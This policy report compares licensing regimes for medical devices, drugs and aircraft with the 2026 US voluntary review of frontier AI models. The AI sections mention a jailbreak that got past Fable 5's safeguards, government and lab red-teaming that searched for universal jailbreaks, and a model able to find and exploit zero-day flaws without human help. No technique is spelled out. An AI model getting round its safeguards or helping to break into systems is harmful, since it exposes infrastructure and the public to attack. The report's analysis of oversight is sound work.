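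Manufacturers cause part of the delay by submitting incomplete files. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. Notified bodies refuse about 3% of applications, most often because the product is outside their field or the application is incomplete. Manufacturers may also fix a problem or give up before they are refused, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of how many unsafe devices the system stops.

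The EU has repeatedly extended its deadlines so that existing devices can stay on the market. It postponed the start of the Medical Device Regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. Manufacturers then had until May 2024 to replace their old certificates, but in 2023, because too few new certificates had been issued, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Some diagnostic tests have until the end of 2029. Old products stay on sale under the rules that the EU considered inadequate after PIP, while the maker of a new and possibly safer implant has to wait. American chemical companies complain that the EPA likewise holds up new products while old ones stay on sale.

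More than half of the medical device companies in the EU have cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to an EY study for the Commission summarised in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. Some of the discontinued products may have been poor or unprofitable, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much patients lost.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, notified bodies would charge small companies less, and they could conduct more audits remotely. This would free up auditors' time. But PIP's employees hid the gel from auditors who visited the factory, and they could have hidden it more easily from auditors on a video call.

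### Notified bodies in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the CE mark to two groups of AI systems that it classes as *high-risk*. The first is AI in products that already need outside certification under other EU laws, such as software that helps to diagnose disease. The second is AI for listed uses in which a mistake could seriously harm someone, including biometric identification, hiring, marking exams, deciding who gets credit or welfare benefits, and some police and border work. A company can conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons.

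The essential requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 43 determines who checks that a system meets them.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties begin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometric system whose maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses | 2 December 2027 |
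| Biometric system without full use of such standards | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product that already needs outside certification | Usually the notified body that certifies the product | 2 August 2028 |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority assesses it instead of a notified body. The Commission can also adopt specifications for use where standards are missing.

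For most of the listed high-risk uses, companies therefore certify their own systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks its own quality system and technical file, signs the declaration and attaches the CE mark. It must also register the system in an EU database, so the authorities know that it exists, and they can demand its file later.

Where a notified body does take part, the AI Act gives it more to examine than TÜV looked at. It assesses the quality system and the technical documentation, and can get access to the training and testing data. If the maker's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. The maker needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system, but not for changes it planned and documented in the original assessment. This rule matters because makers may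 update AI products every few weeks.

This system depends on standards and notified bodies. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to write the necessary standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Member states had until August 2025 to set up the authorities that designate notified bodies, and many were late. In November 2025 the Commission cited both problems when it proposed to delay the high-risk duties, most of which were due to begin in August 2026. It wanted them to start once the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. The resulting amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to those dates.

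The delay spares companies from proving compliance with requirements that no standard explains. It also lets hiring systems stay in use for another sixteen months without the checks that the EU decided they needed. The EU had a similar problem with medical devices, when it made certificates compulsory before there were enough organisations to issue them.

A company can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including a frontier model, without a certificate from a notified body, although the AI Act gives the developer other duties, which the Commission enforces. If a European company builds its hiring software on a frontier model, it must assess the software, but no notified body examines it. The model's developer must give the company information about what the model can and cannot do. Some US proposals would go further than the AI Act by having licensed private auditors examine frontier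 model developers.

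## Licensing in practice: drugs and aircraft

US drug law once treated silence as consent, much as the chemicals law did until 2016. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the application took effect automatically and the company could sell the drug.

Congress passed this law after more than 100 people died from elixir of sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent. Before then, a company could sell a new drug without consulting any federal agency. Ralph Smith, who ran the FDA branch that reviewed new drugs, described the law's first 18 years in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956). Companies had filed 10,350 applications, and 7,365 had taken effect. About 1,800 had stalled because they were incomplete. Companies had withdrawn another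 500, usually after the FDA objected that they had not shown the drug to be safe. The FDA could therefore keep a drug off the market, but only if a reviewer acted before day 60.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined Smith's branch in August 1960. A month later she received her second application, from the Merrell company of Cincinnati. It was for thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe since about 1957. Her supervisors gave it to the newest reviewer because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, Kelsey recalls that every reviewer got a reminder on day 59, in case someone was "asleep at the switch" and a drug went through by accident, as she understood had happened once.

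A chemist who read German noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. A pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed very little of the drug, so their survival of large doses was weak evidence of safety. Kelsey thought that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. On 10 November 1960, just before the deadline, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. This restarted the 60 days, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found more gaps, and Kelsey sent further letters.

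She needed good reasons to keep doing this, because the FDA expected its reviewers to list specific deficiencies. In early 1961 she found an important one in a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, in which a doctor reported painful tingling in the arms and feet of patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter but did not mention it until she asked. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus exposed for most of a pregnancy. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do a longer study. It offered to add a warning to the label instead, and pressed for approval before Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

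On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Thousands of babies outside the United States had been born with severe deformities, often of the arms and legs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

Kelsey described her objections as largely theoretical. She had no evidence that thalidomide harmed unborn children, but also none that it was safe for them. The 1938 law put the burden of proof on the company, so the missing evidence was reason enough to object. Because approval was the default, though, she had to keep objecting. Smithsonian Magazine notes that she did not yet have a backlog. The FDA had only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, many of them half-time, and a busier officer might have accepted the warning label.

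The law's more serious gap was that it exempted drugs that doctors were testing. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), reports that Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to 1,200 American doctors. About 20,000 patients received them, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. Merrell's application had named only thirty or forty investigators, and the FDA did not learn how many other doctors had the drug until after Merrell withdrew the application. Some of these doctors had been told that the drug was nearly on the market and that they need not keep careful records.

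### Approval and proof that a drug works

The *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which became law that October, closed both gaps. Companies could no longer sell a new drug without FDA approval. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The FDA could also withdraw approval if new evidence cast doubt on a drug, and the health secretary could suspend approval immediately if the drug posed an imminent hazard.

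The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that a drug had the effects its maker promised, which they defined as adequate and well-controlled studies, including studies in patients, by qualified experts. This requirement came mainly from hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had held on the drug industry. It had little to do with thalidomide, which did help people sleep. The FDA also had to assess the efficacy of drugs that had come onto the market since 1938.

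The 1962 law let the FDA require animal test results before anyone tested a new drug on people, and require companies to keep records of their trials and report what they found. Doctors had to obtain their patients' consent unless they judged it not feasible or against the patient's interests.

### From the first trial to a decision today

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, but it can begin testing the drug on people before it has that approval. It first sends the FDA an *investigational new drug application* with results from animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. It may start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a *clinical hold*, an order to delay or stop the trial. The FDA can do this if, for example, the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable risk or the company has not provided enough information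 to judge the risk. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

The first people to take a drug may therefore do so because the FDA did not object in time, while the public has to wait for the FDA's decision. The looser rule applies when doctors know least about the drug, but a first trial usually involves a few dozen people who have agreed to take part and are closely observed, and the FDA can stop it at any point. A mistake after approval could affect millions of patients whose doctors are not looking for it.

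If the early trials go well, the company tests the drug on larger groups to find a suitable dose and see whether it seems to work. It then runs bigger trials, often with thousands of patients, to measure the benefits and detect less common side effects. Most drugs fail during testing. If a drug succeeds, the company submits the results in a *new drug application*.

| Stage | What the company sends the FDA | What happens if the FDA does not respond |
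| --- | --- | --- |
| Before human trials | Animal tests and a trial plan | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| During trials | Reports of serious side effects and new trial plans | The trials continue |
| Application to sell | Full results, manufacturing details and a proposed label | The company cannot sell the drug |
| After approval | Reports of side effects | Sales continue |

Under the regulations in the eCFR, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. The review nominally takes 180 days, which the FDA and the company can agree to extend. The FDA then sends either an approval letter or a *complete response letter*, which lists the deficiencies the company would have to fix. Complete response letters resemble the ones Kelsey wrote to Merrell, except that the FDA no longer has to keep sending them to keep a drug off the market.

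### How much the 1962 law cost

The new requirements made applications much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. In 1968 its application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to more than 72,000 pages. Meanwhile, the number of new drugs fell. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) counted 233 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) in the five years to 1961 and 76 in the five years to 1971.

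In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether patients had gained or lost. He reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have bought them at first and then stopped as they learned from experience. He used market shares and prices to compare demand for drugs just after their introduction with demand four years later. He found little difference and concluded that doctors had not been wasting much money on bad drugs.

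To estimate the costs, Peltzman used the pre-1962 relationship between growth in demand for drugs and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments. He attributed the gap between that prediction and the actual number to the amendments. By his estimate, consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. But they lost $300 million to $400 million because there were fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because new drugs provided less competition for old ones. He thought Congress should repeal the amendments.

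FDA officials replied at Senate hearings that the decline had begun before 1962, which Peltzman's model had allowed for. They also argued that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, and that only the less useful ones had disappeared. Peltzman answered that deciding which drugs were important was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a statistically significant change.

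Peltzman's weakest assumption was that doctors could tell which drugs worked. Patients often recover without treatment, so a doctor may go on prescribing a useless drug for years. Senator Gaylord Nelson gave the example of a popular drug that most experts thought doctors should hardly ever use. If such drugs were common before 1962, Peltzman would have mistaken their steady sales for proof of quality and underestimated the benefits of the amendments. Seidman makes a similar point about doctors, but also criticises the FDA for insisting that the benefits outweighed the costs without measuring either.

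Another explanation for the decline was that researchers had already made the easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and a colleague tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was less strict. A shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries, whereas American regulation should have mainly affected the United States. The cost of research per new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States. They estimated that tighter regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost. The comparison is better than a before-and-after count, but the estimate could still include the effects of other changes in the American industry, and many of the companies worked in both countries.

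The costs also favoured large companies. In the five years to 1961, 51 companies introduced at least one new drug, compared with 23 in the five years to 1971. Between those two periods, the four largest companies' share of new drug sales rose from 24% to 49%, while their share of all drug sales barely changed.

### Drug lag

At the hearings, Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs that British patients could get and Americans could not, but he did not provide a list of the drugs Americans were missing. Nelson told him that without one he had no case. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, made a more detailed comparison of the drugs that became available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, and found that the United States was well behind. This delay became known as the *drug lag*. Wardell judged that Britain had gained more from having effective drugs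 sooner than it had lost through side effects.

American companies also began launching their own discoveries abroad first. Of the 57 drugs discovered in the United States that reached Britain in 1960–62, only six reached American patients later than British patients, or not at all. In 1972–74 this was true of 18 of 28, according to Grabowski and Vernon.

The law caused only part of the delay. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs could block new heart and circulation drugs. The agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. The United States approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while Britain kept getting them, according to a 1979 article republished by the Cato Institute. New managers later cleared much of the backlog under the same statute. Wardell acknowledged in 1974 that the FDA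 had improved markedly.

A drug missing from the market may also be more dangerous than it looks. Peltzman and Wardell's side of the debate cited practolol, a British heart drug that some asthma patients could take when they couldn't tolerate the American alternative. Doctors then discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. One drug isn't enough to settle whether the American delays were worthwhile, but lists of missing drugs make delay look more harmful than it is when they include drugs whose side effects nobody has discovered yet.

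Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. The victims of a bad drug can often be identified, but patients rarely know that they would have recovered with a drug that was still under review. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. Wardell wanted to release some drugs earlier and monitor them more closely afterwards, which would have reduced the delay while still requiring approval.

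### Approvals just before a deadline

By 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charges drug companies fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications by set deadlines, at first 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for those that offered a major advance. If it missed that target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

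Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) asked whether the deadlines had made reviewers careless. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of the others.

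The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises the data and correction he published. The correction narrowed the gap. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had serious problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The two sides also disagreed about what share of approvals came near a deadline. An FDA official said it was the vast majority, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, while in Carpenter's figures it was 28%.

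Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) followed this up with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that was absent before the deadlines. They also studied safety problems in 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, the year and the company's experience. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, though this figure is less certain because so few drugs are withdrawn.

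The researchers suspect that reviewers rush the last stages, when they settle the warnings on the label and may consult outside experts. But the FDA did not assign drugs to early or late approval at random. If reviewers spend longer on drugs that worry them, those drugs may both reach the deadline more often and cause more problems after approval. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by comparing similar drugs, but they could match them only on characteristics they had measured. They also acknowledge that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because patients got useful drugs sooner.

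A similar pattern appears where no law sets the deadline. In a 2020 research brief for the Cato Institute, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li summarised their study of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than double the share of an average month. Approvals also bunched at the end of other months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths, even after the researchers accounted for the disease, the size of the market and other differences.

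They found no sign that companies timed their applications to get a December decision, and think that officials were trying to finish pending reviews before the end of the year. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many lives earlier access saved, so they do not conclude that faster approval did more harm than good.

After the 1962 law, a drug could no longer reach the market just because a reviewer missed the deadline. Reviewers are still under time pressure, though. They now have to make a decision themselves, and approving the drug is often the fastest way to satisfy the company and meet the deadline.

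### How the FAA lets companies certify aircraft

An FDA reviewer relies on a drug company's tests but works for the government. In aviation, the licensing authority delegates much of the review itself to the manufacturer. A company cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, which requires comparing thousands of drawings, calculations and test results with the safety rules. Congress has long allowed the FAA to appoint private engineers for this work because the agency has never had enough of its own.

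The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly, even if they worked for the manufacturer. In 2005 it created *organization designation authorization*, under which it authorises a company as a whole. The company then chooses the employees who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether its designs meet the rules. Boeing received this authorization in 2009. The employees it chose reported to Boeing managers, while a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

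Delegation makes use of the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft better than any outsider, and lets the FAA concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. Commercial flying became extremely safe during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation. But the FAA depends on the manufacturer for much of the information it needs to recognise which parts are dangerous.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

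Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s as a more efficient version of an airliner that dated from the 1960s. The FAA kept many of the early decisions but gradually handed more to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The agency certified the MAX in March 2017.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail without a command from the pilots. The original version activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. A false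 reading from a single sensor could activate the revised software repeatedly.

Some FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but the inspector general found that key FAA engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots would need. The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA described the weaker version. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. Those officials left MCAS out of their report, and airlines' manuals and training materials did not explain it. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

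In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House transportation committee, which investigated the MAX for 18 months, found that several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

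On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both cases a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

After the first crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and many other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The FAA had the power to stop the flights at any time, but was slow to reverse its earlier judgement.

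The FAA licensed the 737 MAX, but Boeing employees had made most of the findings behind the licence, and some of the FAA's own specialists had not seen the information they needed. Licensing provides an independent check only if the people who examine the evidence are independent. Their independence is most at risk when the managers who set the production schedule also set their pay. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% said they had felt undue pressure.

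More government reviewers might not have caught the fault. The House committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on other safety questions. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and that the FAA should keep it.

### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority since

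Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and give these employees an FAA adviser to consult. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the controls without a command from the pilots. Before it delegates decisions on a critical new design feature, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

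These rules address what went wrong with MCAS, but they still depend on employees being willing to report bad news about their employer's product. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the work in a way that made retaliation by managers harder. The panel found that retaliation was still possible, and that many employees did not understand how to report safety concerns.

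A month earlier, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. The fault was in manufacturing, not design, but it raised the same question of how much the FAA should trust Boeing's own checks. The agency limited production of the MAX and sent more inspectors to the factories.

The FAA has since returned some certification work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, though it can withdraw it earlier. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some of the airworthiness certificates that each new aircraft needs before delivery. FAA inspectors had issued these certificates themselves for the MAX since 2019 and for the 787, a larger airliner, since 2022. Boeing and the FAA now issue them in alternate weeks, which the agency said would free its inspectors to spend more time watching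 how Boeing builds the aircraft.

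## The voluntary US review of frontier AI models in 2026

Developers of frontier AI models need no federal permission to release them in the United States, unlike makers of drugs or airliners. Several developers still show their models to government testers under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 the government went further, forcing one company to withdraw two models already in use and persuading another to hold back a new one.

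### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that later became CAISI. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release and would suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

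On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. By then CAISI had renegotiated the older ones to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

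The US review is a voluntary consultation, much like the FDA's for genetically engineered crops, but with less public information. The FDA ends a crop consultation with a letter and adds the crop to a public list. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the first two AI agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests.

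### Mythos and the cancelled ceremony

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (security holes unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. It needed no human help after the first instruction. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of such flaws in critical infrastructure.

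The company decided not to release the model publicly. It gave access to a limited group of infrastructure operators and open-source developers so they could start repairing their software. No law required this caution, and another company could have started selling a similar model the same day.

Until then, the White House had favoured less oversight. Trump had scrapped an order by President Biden that made companies share their safety test results with the government. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a review. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

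Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the president's chief adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime and help China catch up. Days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to make testing compulsory.

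The draft order would have given the government access to models for 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that this was a real drawback, since a participating company would release its models later than one that stayed out. They also noted doubts about whether CAISI could keep up with new models. They still favoured the order, arguing that without settled rules, officials would seek access through unofficial channels on terms that changed from case to case, and would overreact after the first serious attack.

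### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June that cut the 90 days to 30. Most of it concerns the government's own computer security. Section 3, which deals with AI models, appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under this section, officials must develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The benchmark measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government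 Is Your Customer*, therefore compares the designation to a classified risk label and warns against reading it as a seal of approval.

The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
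- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Officials have no decision to make at the end of the period. The order sets no consequences for a bad test result or for a failure to finish the tests.

A final clause provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't sue under it for an explanation of the NSA's designation or for a quicker review.

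The companies welcomed the order. OpenAI promised to take part, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it an important step.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for every customer.

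Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known security flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government's letter didn't give enough detail to check the company's account.

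Fable 5 had been through voluntary testing in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

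Consulting the government before release therefore did not protect Anthropic afterwards. An FDA letter does not protect a food company either, since the agency can act on new evidence. But food law contains a safety standard, however loose, whereas officials and AI companies had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify stopping a model. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that one person familiar with the episode thought a common severity scale might have avoided the export controls.

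Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The same official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. By that account, officials wanted to keep the model from everyone for a while, and export law was the means available to them.

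### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell an individual company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The government therefore required a licence for these two models, but under export law and after their release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The department relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it restricted foreign nationals of every country and identified no such use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

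Even if the department could control the models, it had to treat use of them as an export. Under its rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has in effect exported it to that person's country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but a customer of Fable 5 doesn't receive the weights, only answers to questions sent over the internet. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

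The department's best reply is that a model's answers might give away much of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this reply is probably not enough, because the rules let companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreigners in the United States even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech made similar arguments when it sued the government on 23 June.

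The government first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. The arrangement also resembles a conditional licence that covers models Anthropic has not built yet.

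### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's wording suggests that it chose the partners and told officials who they were. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report by The Information that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case.

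The model had not reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety rules. It had found flaws in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still saw some reason for a phased launch, because its tests could not cover every way people might use the model. But OpenAI objected to the government's role, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. A lawyer for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the government's request a "power grab" in The National (2026).

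OpenAI said it complied because this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. It evidently expected that refusing would delay the release more. It has not said that it feared export controls, so the evidence that Anthropic's treatment influenced it is mainly the timing. The inference is still reasonable. Firms in other industries told Parrillo that they followed officially optional advice because the agency controlled something else they needed, and OpenAI had just seen how much the Commerce Department could take away.

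CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, after 13 days of limited access. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but did not describe them. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) also reports his view that government testing is good if the process is "understandable, fair and quick".

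### "No such permission is required or granted"

OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the same. But a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

Both accounts could be true. A company that officials have asked to hold back a product can reasonably call it a green light when they drop the request, even though its legal position has not changed. OpenAI had the same legal freedom to release GPT-5.6 on 26 June as on 9 July.

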